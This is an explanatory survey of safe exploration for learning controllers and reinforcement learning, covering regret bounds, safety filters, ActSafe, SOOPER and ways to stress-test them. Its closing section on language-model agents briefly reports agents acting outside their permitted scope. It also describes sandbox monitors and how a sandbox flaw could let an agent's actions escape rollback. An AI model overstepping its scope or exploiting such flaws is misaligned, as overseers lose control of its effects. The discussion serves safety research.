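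Some linear benchmarks are stronger. Li and colleagues show that theirs does at least as well, in long-run average cost, as a well-known form of robust MPC published in 2005. However, that MPC scheme can start safely from much further away, an advantage that long-run average cost does not reflect.

Truncated linear controllers may not be the best safe controllers. Schiffer and Janson leave open whether any algorithm can achieve √T regret, or even T^(2/3) regret, against the best of all safe controllers.

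### Several dimensions

In one dimension, a single input can put the expected next position anywhere between the limits. A drone's thrust changes its speed first and its position later, so the drone may not be able to return to the permitted region in one step. Schiffer and Janson expect their T^(2/3) result to extend to several dimensions but do not know whether √T is possible there for all noise distributions.

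Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, achieve √T regret in several dimensions with a weaker form of safety, in which each constraint must hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. Because the noise is normally distributed, this turns a limit on the state into a limit on its variance. For example, if a position with mean zero must stay below 1 with probability 0.99, its standard deviation can be at most 0.43.

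The algorithm first looks for the combination of variances that minimizes the control objective, among those that at least one plausible model allows. It then mixes these variances with those under a known safe controller until the result satisfies the constraints despite the remaining model error. The required margin depends on the model's uncertainty in the directions the chosen controller uses, so the algorithm does not need to learn every direction equally well. It calculates a new target only after gaining substantial information, and moves towards it slowly so that the actual variances stay close to the intended ones.

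| | Dimensions | Safety condition | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Several | Every step, for all bounded noise | Best safe linear controller | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson (2025) | One | Limits on expected next position | Best truncated linear controller | √T |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Several | Probability at each step | Best linear controller under the same condition | √T |

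A per-step guarantee like that of Hutchinson and colleagues still allows many violations over a long run, so it might suit a room's temperature range but not a drone near a wall. For strict limits in several dimensions, the best rate that Hutchinson and colleagues report from earlier work is T^(2/3), and the only general lower bound that any of these papers cites is the √T bound for systems without constraints. Strict safety may therefore slow learning in such systems, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

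## Combining the control formulation with reinforcement learning

Most of the controllers described so far solve an optimisation problem at every time step. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually improves its policy between episodes, so the machine only has to evaluate a finished policy, often a neural network, while it runs. This saves computing time. The policy can also take inputs such as camera images, for which tubes and safe sets are very hard to compute.

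The control ideas still apply after this change, but in a different form. The learner still keeps a model set and judges safety pessimistically, but it judges whole policies instead of single plans. A set of safe policies replaces the safe set of states. Most methods also rely on someone resetting the machine after each episode, so a policy doesn't have to end in a state from which the next experiment can begin. The definition of "safe" changes the most.

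### A budget instead of a limit

The usual form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) introduced earlier. With a reward r and a separate cost c at each step, the learner has to

maximise E[sum of r(xₜ, uₜ)] subject to E[sum of c(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ ξ

Both sums run over one episode, ξ is the budget, and the expectations average over the noise and the starting states.

Suppose a small racing car can reach its goal through a narrow gap between two tyres or by a slower detour that stays away from them. The cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy, so hard impacts count for more. Driving through the gap carries a 2 per cent chance of a collision with a cost of 20, so the expected cost is 0.4. This is within the budget of 0.5, so the best policy for this CMDP drives through the gap every time. Over 100 episodes, the probability of at least one hard collision is 87 per cent. A state constraint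 that forbids touching a tyre would rule out the gap, however rare the collisions are.

Prajapat and colleagues note that a policy that respects state constraints is also safe in the CMDP sense, but the converse need not hold. Setting the budget to zero rarely makes the two notions of safety equivalent with the methods below, because their theorems assume normally distributed noise. Such noise can push the car anywhere with some small probability, so its expected cost is never exactly zero.

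A budget works well for describing harm that adds up, such as tyre wear or light bumps, but not harm that ends the experiment.

### Why many methods are safe only at the end

A common way to solve a CMDP is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight λ. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the weight:

new λ = max{0, λ + step size · (measured cost − ξ)}

If λ starts at zero, the learner ignores cost until it has gone over the budget. With a step size of 0.1, a budget of 5 and a measured cost of 25, λ rises to 2 after the first batch, but the machine has already had the accidents. λ may later settle at a value that keeps the final policy within budget. This method is sensible in a simulator, where early accidents do no damage.

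*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in many CMDP algorithms. Safe exploration requires the budget to hold in every episode, including the first.

### A filter around an ordinary learner

The simplest remedy is to leave the learner unchanged and put a safety filter, like the predictive one described earlier, between it and the machine. If the model set contains the true dynamics, the filter can enforce state constraints from the first step.

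The drawback is that the filter also determines what data the learner gets. From the centre of the rail, for example, the slider's filter would at first replace every proposal between 0.6 and 1 with 0.6. The learner would see the same outcome for all of them and have no reason to prefer one. The filter picks the safe input nearest to the proposal, regardless of how much the learner would find out. It would therefore never move the slider to 0.65 in order to try the full push to the left, which is safe from there and more informative.

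*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) warns that exploration under a filter can be arbitrarily bad. The learner also loses its optimality guarantee, because the proof assumes that it can try the actions it chooses. If the learner records the input it proposed instead of the one the filter applied, it will fit its model to inputs the system never received.

### A filter that measures its own errors

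Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, pair a filter with a learner that explores deliberately. Their method, SafeCARL, is for control-affine systems, whose dynamics have the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + g(x(k))·u(k) + noise

In many systems, such as robot arms and quadrotors, doubling the input from a given state doubles its effect. Several earlier methods, including the one by Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt for quadrotors, learn a correction to f but assume that g is known. Suppose a model uses a mass of 0.8 kg for a drone whose true mass is 1 kg. It then overestimates the acceleration from a thrust F by F/0.8 − F, or 0.25·F. This error depends on the input, so a correction that depends only on the state can't remove it. SafeCARL learns corrections to both f and g.

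Each episode goes through these steps:

1. **Fit the model.** The unknown part of the dynamics is a weighted sum of 100 random sine and cosine features. A regression on all the data so far gives the best weights and a normal distribution around them.
2. **Draw a model.** The algorithm draws one set of weights from this distribution and plans with it for the whole episode. This is Thompson sampling. While the data are scarce, the draws differ a lot, so the system tries different things.
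3. **Plan.** At each time step, the planner simulates 500 random input sequences under the drawn model and averages them, giving more weight to those with a low cost. This form of MPC is called model predictive path integral control.
4. **Filter.** The controller applies the input closest to the planned one for which h(next x) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x) + S, where h is a barrier function.

The margin S comes from adaptive conformal prediction. The controller records how far its predictions of the barrier condition were from the measured values and sets S to a high quantile of these errors. When an error exceeds S, the controller raises the quantile level, and otherwise it lowers it slightly. If the target is for 2 per cent of errors to exceed S, each increase is 49 times as large as each decrease.

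This update keeps the share of misses near 2 per cent over a long run. The paper's safety theorem uses a stronger statement, that the margin holds with 98 per cent probability at each step. This doesn't follow from the update rule alone, because misses could cluster when the drone enters unfamiliar states. A larger S also makes it more likely that no permitted input satisfies the barrier condition.

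In simulation, the margin made a large difference. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which the system never left the safe region during training.

| | Cartpole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier learner without a filter | 0 | 0 |
| Filter without the margin S | 19 | 0 |
| SafeCARL | 100 | 98 |

The quadrotor had nine state variables and flew in an unmodelled wind. Its goal was at 3 metres, and its height limit was 3.2 metres. With the filter but no margin, its worst violation in a run was on average equivalent to flying about 5 cm too high with no vertical speed, compared with 39 cm without any filter. The margin therefore mostly corrected a small but regular overshoot.

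The control-affine form also makes the filter fast. Because the predicted next state is linear in the input, the filter solves a convex problem, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds for the quadrotor, compared with 3.3 milliseconds for a version without this structure. It remains unclear how much the filter reduces performance, because Zhou and colleagues switched off the safety constraint when they compared rewards with those of a planner that knew the true dynamics. They leave tests on real machines to future work.

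### ActSafe: exploring within a set of safe policies

ActSafe accounts for safety when choosing a policy, so the learner doesn't keep proposing actions that a filter will reject. It extends OPAX, the algorithm that explores wherever its model is most uncertain, by adding pessimism about safety.

The algorithm has two stages. In each episode of the first, it ignores the reward and chooses a policy π and a model f to

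maximise E[sum of ‖s(xₜ, uₜ)‖] over safe policies π and models f in the model set

The vector s contains the epistemic standard deviations of the predicted next state. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget under every model in the set. The model that predicts the most informative path can therefore differ from the one that predicts the highest cost. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe moves to the second stage and maximises the reward over the policies identified as safe by then.

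The first stage is necessary because the best policy may not be in the initial safe set. In the idealised algorithm, a new policy joins the set if

worst-case cost of a known safe policy + distance between the two policies ≤ ξ

The distance between two policies is an upper bound on how much switching from one to the other could add to the cost. If the budget is 5 and a known policy has a worst-case cost of 4.5, only policies within a distance of 0.5 from it can be added to the safe set. If new data lower that worst-case cost to 3, policies up to a distance of 2 can be added. These data may come from driving that earns no reward, so a learner that only follows the reward might never collect them.

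As and colleagues prove two results for Gaussian process models with a known norm bound B, normally distributed noise and at least one initial safe policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After a limited number of episodes, the final policy is also within ε of the best policy that safe expansion could have reached. A better policy may exist that cannot be reached through a chain of safe policies, as is also the case for SageDynX, the method that learns dynamics without resets.

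The limit on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps per episode, so doubling T multiplies the limit by at least 64. The limit is useful for proving that exploration ends, but not for predicting when.

Tests with Gaussian processes came close to the theory. Over ten episodes each on a pendulum and a cartpole, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring, whereas OPAX and a version of ActSafe that planned with the average model both did. ActSafe's final reward was lower than that of either alternative.

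### Learning from images

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that predict a compressed version of the image. A simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons and push a box while avoiding hazards. Over ten random seeds, ActSafe broke the constraint far less than three other algorithms. Its reward was slightly lower than that of LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method that had much higher safety costs.

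In another set of three tasks, the robot received a reward only on success. ActSafe did much better than a version that followed the reward from the start, and it broke the constraint once. On a cartpole with similarly rare rewards, a learner that began with random, unsafe actions still learned a worse model than ActSafe.

An untrained network can't tell what is safe, so every algorithm in these experiments first collected 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. The researchers compare this to supervised practice in a controlled setting and point out that it produced less than 5 per cent of all the data. On a drone with 50 control steps per second, it would take more than an hour of flying without protection. The image experiments therefore show that an agent can become much safer after an unsafe start, which is a weaker result than the theorem's.

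### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

A designer can often start with something better than an untrained network, since a simulator or old recordings may be enough to train a policy that is slow but safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds its algorithm, SOOPER, around such a prior policy, used both as the backup policy and to guide learning.

At each step, the learner proposes an action u. SOOPER then estimates the pessimistic future cost Q(x, u) of taking that action once and following the prior policy from then on. The agent takes the action if

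cost so far + γᵗ·Q(xₜ, uₜ) < ξ

Otherwise, it switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and the cost so far is discounted in the same way.

This is another form of returnability. A predictive safety filter checks whether the system can reach the safe set after the next input, and SOOPER checks whether the agent can still hand over to the prior policy without exceeding its safety budget. Because the rule tracks how much of that budget the agent has already used, an agent that has been careful can later enter situations that the prior policy would avoid.

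Suppose the budget is 10 and discounting is negligible. After a cost of 4, the learner proposes an action with a predicted future cost of 5. The total is 9, which is within the budget, so the agent takes the action. It costs 1 and leaves the car in an awkward place, where the next proposal has a predicted future cost of 6. The total is now 11, so the prior policy takes over. Its next action may be less risky, but the expected total for this episode could already be above 10. The guarantee still holds because it covers the average over all the outcomes that were possible after the last accepted action, not each outcome separately.

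The proof has two cases. If the agent switches, the last check ensured that the expected total would stay within the budget. If it never switches, its accumulated cost never reaches the budget. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, provided the model set is right and the prior policy is safe under every model in the initial set.

Discounting weakens this guarantee for long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 200 steps adds only 13 per cent of its cost to the discounted total. The experiments used a stricter test by measuring undiscounted costs.

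### What the pessimism costs

Finding the worst model in the set at every step would take far too long. SOOPER instead predicts with the average model and adds a penalty λ·‖s(x, u)‖ to the cost of each step. Wendl and colleagues prove that this gives a valid upper bound if

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)·β/σ

Here C is the larger of the highest cost per step and the bound on the kernel, n is the number of state variables, β is the multiplier for the confidence band, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

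With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, this weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of each step, although the real cost can't exceed 1. With a budget of 10, the prior policy would take over almost immediately. A usable λ may therefore have to be much smaller than the theorem requires. In a test on the cartpole, larger weights made SOOPER meet the constraint more reliably but lowered its rewards.

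### Planning in a simulation that ends early

SOOPER trains its learner in episodes simulated with the learned model. An episode ends as soon as the rule would switch to the prior policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to the prior policy's lowest possible return from that point under any model in the set.

If the prior policy would earn at least 20 from some state and the learner could safely earn 50 by continuing, then triggering the fallback loses 30. The learner therefore has a reason to find safe actions better than the prior policy's. If it can't find any, the fallback is the right choice. The simulated problem has no separate safety constraint, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. Adding an uncertainty bonus to the same objective covers both exploring and expanding the set of safe policies.

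Two tests show what these endings contribute. When the researchers removed them, the learner failed to reach the best safe performance on the cartpole and the racing car, because its training gave no signal that the prior policy would take over. The researchers also put the switching rule around an ordinary CMDP algorithm. This version has the same safety guarantee, but it learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards in every environment. This comparison is the closest these studies come to measuring the filter problem directly, since it shows that the same protection works better when the learner can anticipate it.

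### Regret in every episode

ActSafe's guarantee concerns the policy it ends with, so its performance during the first stage can be arbitrarily poor. Wendl and colleagues bound the cumulative regret instead, which adds up the shortfall from the best safe policy over all N episodes. The bound is of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ is the information capacity, the most information the agent could gain from about N·log N measurements. For very smooth kernels, Γ grows only logarithmically, and the average regret per episode falls towards zero. If Γ grows faster than about N^(1/7), however, the bound grows faster than N and promises nothing. The result is therefore much more useful for smooth dynamics than for rough ones, such as a walking robot's contact with the ground.

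The theorems also assume that from every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. This is a strong assumption for a policy from a simulator, which may drive safely from the start line but recover badly from a skid that it would never have caused itself.

### Benchmarks and a real car

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a racing car. They trained each prior policy under altered dynamics, for example with a different pole length, or with a car model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks. On each task, its reward was the highest, or about equal to the highest, among the algorithms that stayed within the budget. The researchers estimated each cost by averaging over 128 episodes, so individual episodes could still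 have exceeded the budget, which the theorem also allows.

SOOPER also stayed within its budget on a cartpole task where it received only three small greyscale images at a time, although it relied on an image encoder that the researchers had trained beforehand.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control steps per second. Delays in the steering and position measurements made the car harder to predict. With a prior policy from a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and met the constraint throughout training, on average over five repetitions. It also improved safely on a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

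A good prior policy matters for learning speed as well as safety. In a navigation task with the goal radius halved, SOOPER and a method whose backup only braked both met the constraint, but the braking method learned more slowly. Learners that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even when a prior policy protected them.

Wendl and colleagues name two open problems: learning without resets, and enforcing constraints with high probability in particular states instead of on average. The control methods in the earlier sections were designed to do both.

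### Checking every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SOOPER, object that penalties like SOOPER's are often too conservative and that uncertainty bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of complete models and requires the policy to stay within a tightened budget under each of them. It also replaces the bonus with a constraint, so the policy can maximize the reward alone as long as its path is informative enough. The designer still has to set a threshold for "enough", but the learner explores only when the task provides too little data.

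With Gaussian process models, SBSRL provably keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode and finds a near-optimal policy after a limited number of episodes. These guarantees require one sample to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, as in the earlier sampling method for MPC. The paper's lower bound on the chance that a single sample is close enough is at most exp(−n·B²/2) for n state variables. With n = 4 and B = 10, this is e^(−200), and the formula would require more than 10⁸⁷ samples. As with SOOPER's λ, the setting required by the theorem is impractical for difficult problems. The researchers acknowledge that the number of samples can be large and report that far fewer were enough in practice.

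### How the methods compare

The table below extends a comparison that Prajapat and colleagues published with SageDynX. They chose the criteria, and their own method is the only one in their table that fully meets all of them. The original table does not include the last column or the rows for SafeCARL, SOOPER and SBSRL. "On average" means the expected cost per episode stays within a budget.

| | Safe during training | Safe at the end | Near-optimal | Needs resets | Handles unknown dynamics | Largest problem shown |
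|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CMDP methods | No | Theorem, on average | Theorem, mostly for small finite problems | Yes | Yes | Simulated humanoid |
| Safety filter | Theorem, every step | Theorem, every step | No guarantee | No | Yes | Physical quadrotor |
| SafeCARL | Observed in 98 to 100% of runs; theorem per step, with the gap described above | As during training | Observed only with the filter off | Yes, in its tests | Yes, if control-affine | Simulated quadrotor, 9 state variables |
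| ActSafe | Theorem, on average; observed for images, after an unsafe warm-up | As during training | Theorem | Yes | Yes | Simulated robot with camera images |
| SOOPER | Theorem, on average; also observed | As during training | Theorem, counting every episode | Yes | Yes | Simulated humanoid; physical racing car |
| SBSRL | Theorem, on average; also observed | As during training | Theorem | Yes | Yes | Simulated benchmarks; physical robot |
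| SageDynX | Theorem, every step; also observed | As during training | Theorem, over a finite horizon | No | Yes | Simulated drone, 6 state variables |

For most methods, the theorems cover a different version from the one in the last column. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL have proofs for Gaussian processes but use neural networks on their largest problems, and the SageDynX simulations left out the constraint tightening that its proof requires. The evidence for safety on the largest problems is therefore experimental, usually from five or ten repetitions.

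The kind of harm matters more to a designer than the number of favourable entries in a table row. If harm adds up slowly, someone can reset the machine, and a cautious policy already exists, SOOPER has the best evidence because it has worked on a real car. If a single contact with the wall would destroy the machine, a guarantee about the average over episodes is unsuitable, and a filter or SageDynX is the better choice, even though it may limit the designer to a smaller problem.

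## Testing a safe exploration method and finding its limits

After choosing a type of method, someone still has to decide whether a particular controller, with particular settings, may experiment on a particular machine. The evidence is usually a proof, some simulations and perhaps a hardware trial.

### Proofs, simulations and hardware trials

A proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, including runs that nobody has tried, but it cannot show that a real machine meets those assumptions. It also covers only the algorithm in the theorem, which often differs slightly from the one in the software.

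In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a safety filter for software that recommends insulin and meals to simulated diabetes patients. The filter predicts each patient's blood glucose, which should not fall below 70 mg/dL. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictions never exceed the true values by more than ε. A theorem then guarantees that if the filter blocks every action with a predicted value below 70 + ε, the true value stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The researchers set the threshold at 80, so ε is 10. But their software only makes the rejected actions less likely, and it stops checking predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80. The theorem does not cover either of these choices.

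A simulation can run thousands of times, and its designer knows the true dynamics, so a tester can check whether the model set still contains them. However, the simulation includes only the effects its designer programmed. Hardware trials include real delays, wear and sensor faults, but they are few and may never encounter the worst conditions. They are best for finding effects the simulator omits, with a net or tether to protect the machine.

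### What a clean test record shows

If a method fails in a fraction q of runs, the probability of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Runs, all without failure | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on failure rate | 45% | 26% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

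Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence that a method is safe, because a method that fails in 4 per cent of runs would pass such a test about two times in three.

SageDynX completed ten simulated runs on each task without a failure, which gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 26 per cent on the probability of failure for each task. SafeCARL's quadrotor stayed safe in 98 of 100 runs, which gives a bound of 6.2 per cent. The hardware test by Wendl and colleagues had five repetitions, so its bound would be at least 45 per cent even if all five were safe.

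A ten-minute flight may contain 30,000 control steps, but it counts as one run because a single wrong drag coefficient affects every step. The count must also restart whenever engineers change the method. If they test five versions ten times each, and each version fails in 20 per cent of runs, there is a 43 per cent chance that at least one version will show no failures.

A planner that checks many candidate manoeuvres has the same problem. Naveed and colleagues allow for up to 64 tests each time their controller plans. For a single test, 1,000 simulations with no failures would give an upper bound of 0.30 per cent on the probability of failure. Dividing the permitted 5 per cent error among 64 tests raises that bound to 0.71 per cent.

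They also point out that this certificate covers only one planning time, and only the instants at which the simulation checks the constraints, so the car could break a limit between checks. The permitted failure rates of successive plans can also add up. With a tolerance of 1 per cent per plan, the total reaches 100 per cent after 100 plans, and the certificates alone then guarantee nothing about the whole drive.

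Random tests can miss dangerous combinations of parameters. If a crash requires three parameters to be in the worst tenth of their ranges at once, only one uniform draw in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test of 300 runs has a 26 per cent chance of including such a draw. Testers should therefore try the extremes deliberately. Ten uncertain parameters have 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values, so using an optimiser to search for failures soon becomes more practical than testing every combination. The formula for clean runs does not apply to deliberately chosen cases, so testers need both random and deliberate tests.

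### Why a theorem's probability is not a failure rate

In the robust methods, δ limits the chance that the model set excludes the true dynamics, provided that all the assumptions hold. Even when the set does exclude them, the machine may never visit the states where the error matters. The real failure rate can therefore be far below δ, so a theorem with δ = 0.01 does not predict that one run in a hundred will fail.

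If an assumption is false, the rate can be far above δ. Fiedler and colleagues found this on their worst test function when they gave SafeOpt too small a norm bound.

A measured failure rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Neither δ nor a measured rate can replace the other, so someone deciding whether to accept a method should ask for δ with its assumptions, and also for the number of failures, the number of independent runs and the test conditions.

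### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

A good stress test violates one of the controller's design assumptions without adjusting the controller to account for it. In the slider example, the controller is designed for a motor strength b between 0.5 and 1.5 and noise that never exceeds 0.1, and it must keep the slider between −1 and 1 on its rail.

Suppose the noise can actually reach 0.15. If b is 1, the first push of 0.6 may move the slider to 0.75. The controller then infers that b lies between 1.083 and 1.417, which excludes the true value. The slider is still well within its limits, so a tester who counted only violations would record a success. In simulation, the tester should also record how often the model set excludes the true dynamics. This push would break the limit only if b exceeded about 1.42, so larger noise combined with extreme parameters is worth testing.

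Learning can make a controller less safe if the dynamics later change. After two experiments, the controller has narrowed b to between 0.95 and 1.15 and allows pushes of up to 0.783 from the centre. If a new battery then raises b to 1.2, such a push could take the slider to 1.04. The original interval included 1.2, so the controller would have been safer if it had kept that interval. Testers should change the dynamics after the model set has become small, when the controller has the least margin.

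Delay can make the backup controller unsafe. Suppose the controller u = −x uses the position from one step earlier, b is 1.5, and the slider has been resting at 0.3, inside the safe set. Without noise, its next positions are −0.15, −0.6, −0.375, 0.525 and 1.0875, so it leaves the rail at the fifth step. Without the delay, the same controller would have halved the slider's distance from the centre at every step.

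Inaccurate sensors affect both learning and safety. If each position reading can be wrong by up to 0.05, the measured change between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, in addition to the noise. The controller must then double its error bound to 0.2, so a push of 0.6 confines b to an interval of width 0.67 instead of 0.33. It must also stay 0.05 further from each limit. Naveed and colleagues assume that the controller knows the state exactly, so their proof would not cover a test with realistic sensors.

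A wrong kernel is harder to notice, because the mean prediction can still be accurate. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues tested several kernels on a simulated two-state system whose unknown part was quadratic. With kernels from the radial basis function family, which includes the squared exponential, the predictions explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the test data, but the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only about 34 per cent of the true values. A rougher Matérn kernel predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained 74.5 per cent of the true values. Testers should therefore check how often the intervals contain the true values, as well as how accurate the predictions are. The researchers suggest recalibrating the intervals on held-out data, which has the same weakness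 here as for ensembles.

Exploration can remain safe even with the wrong kernel. Tokmak and colleagues ran their algorithm with kernels that differed from the one used to construct the test function, and it still explored safely, though they offer no guarantee for this case. Their algorithm estimates the norm bound from data, which may have partly compensated for the wrong kernel.

To test the solver, an engineer can shorten its time limit until it often fails, then check that the controller falls back on its last verified plan. The check should not rely on the solver's report of success. The controller of Tonini and colleagues, for example, includes a slack variable that lets the solver return an input even when no input meets the safety condition. Their proof requires the slack to be zero, so the log should record the slack at every step as well as whether the solver finished.

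### Published stress tests

Kwon and colleagues tested whether policies trained to be safe on one patient remain safe on others. They trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on a single simulated patient per age group and type of treatment, then tested the policies on nine unseen patients. The goal was to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80 per cent of the time, with a clinical risk index below 5.

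Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the unseen ones, where their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, did poorly on both groups, with time in range below 40 per cent.

Adding the predictive filter changed time in range by between −0.2 and +14.2 points, depending on the algorithm and type of diabetes. It helped most when the original policy was already fairly good. For patients with type 2 diabetes and no insulin pump, it improved time in range for every algorithm but made glucose more variable for three of them. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made matters worse. Backup policies need their own stress tests because they can fail as this one did: it corrected high glucose so strongly that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, and the cycle repeated.

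*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes, comparing 23 reinforcement learning algorithms under 273 settings that included noise, altered physics and delay. Most of the algorithms were robust ones, designed to tolerate changed conditions. Each result used five training seeds and 20 test episodes per condition. On a scale with fixed reference scores at 0 and 100, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the others under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups performed worse as the changes grew.

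An algorithm's purpose did not reliably predict where it would do best. One designed for errors in observations also outperformed the others when the errors were in the actions. When several conditions changed at once, the strongest online and offline algorithms both fell below half their normal scores, so passing separate tests for noise, delay and altered physics does not guarantee that an algorithm can handle them together.

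An algorithm can also score highly on a task while behaving unsafely. Two algorithms each scored 99.6 per cent at opening a drawer with a simulated robot arm. One, trained under randomly varied physics, never kept its joint movements within the safety budget. The other, which also penalised uncertainty about safety, stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes.

Both studies froze the policies before changing the conditions, so neither measured violations during learning. To test an exploring controller, the tester has to change the conditions while the controller is still collecting data. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) warns against false confidence in probabilistic guarantees when their modelling assumptions don't hold, and recommends using a safety filter as one of several layers of protection.

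### Where the approach runs out

Having many state variables makes every stage harder, from collecting data to finding a safe set. Of the methods described earlier, those that have controlled humanoids limit only average cost. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the two highest-scoring policies on a simulated humanoid survived only about a quarter of the time when their commands were delayed. Where known physics cannot reduce the unknowns to a few, learning in a simulator is safer than applying the proof beyond the conditions it covers.

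Contact with the ground undermines the assumption that nearby states behave alike. Suppose a robot's foot comes down at 2 m/s and stops within the last millimetre above the floor. Its speed at the next time step can then differ by 2 m/s between heights a millimetre apart, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 2,000 per second. With that constant, a measurement taken one centimetre away leaves an uncertainty of up to 20 m/s, which is too large for planning. Using separate models for the foot in the air and on the ground avoids this problem, but the controller must still allow for both models wherever it is unsure of the floor's height.

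Hidden state affects some methods more than others. Suppose an unmeasured, constant push of 0.05 acts on the slider. Set membership remains valid if the push and the noise together never exceed 0.1, because its bound allows errors that always point the same way. A statistical model that assumes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would underestimate its error. After 100 measurements at u = 1, its standard error for b would be about 0.01, but the push would have shifted its estimate by 0.05.

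Kwon and colleagues' filter estimates hidden differences between patients from each patient's recent history, but the researchers acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. Using cameras adds another difficulty because the controller has to infer the physical state from an image. In a simulated battery-insertion task, Chen and colleagues found that a robot policy kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent under the heaviest image blur.

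Other agents can change their behaviour in response to the controller. A driver who gives way to a slowly merging car may not do so once the car merges more boldly. Data from cautious driving then no longer describe how the driver behaves, and a model that the controller has discarded may become correct again. With a worst-case bound, the controller need not predict what people will do, but the bound soon becomes too cautious. If a pedestrian can walk at 2 m/s in any direction, the region to avoid after three seconds has a radius of six metres, enough to block most streets.

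### Language-model agents

Language-model agents that run commands on computers also learn by acting. In 2026, laboratories paused some reinforcement learning after agents acted outside their permitted scope.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a structure much like the one in this field, combining a world model, a written safety specification and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee relative to the model. The model can omit details, but it should cover every future effect relevant to safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn such models while they act, along with a symbolic version that software can check.

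A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, provides several ingredients for safe exploration. Software can record the files and running processes, a rule can list the permitted network addresses, and a saved snapshot provides a state to return to. A monitor could allow only actions that restoring the snapshot would undo. Being able to return in this way is useful even without a numerical guarantee.

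The comparison is much weaker outside the sandbox, where the state includes other people's computers and decisions, which nobody can measure completely. It is easy to list forbidden addresses but hard to write a rule against deceiving someone. An agent also can't take back an email it has sent.

A calibrated model set is the hardest requirement to meet. Control methods assume that similar inputs have similar effects, but changing one character in a command can make it delete a different directory, so tests on familiar commands give little basis for bounding the effects of new ones. The sandbox may also have a flaw that its model omits. If an agent's actions exploit that flaw, restoring the snapshot will not undo their effects outside the sandbox.
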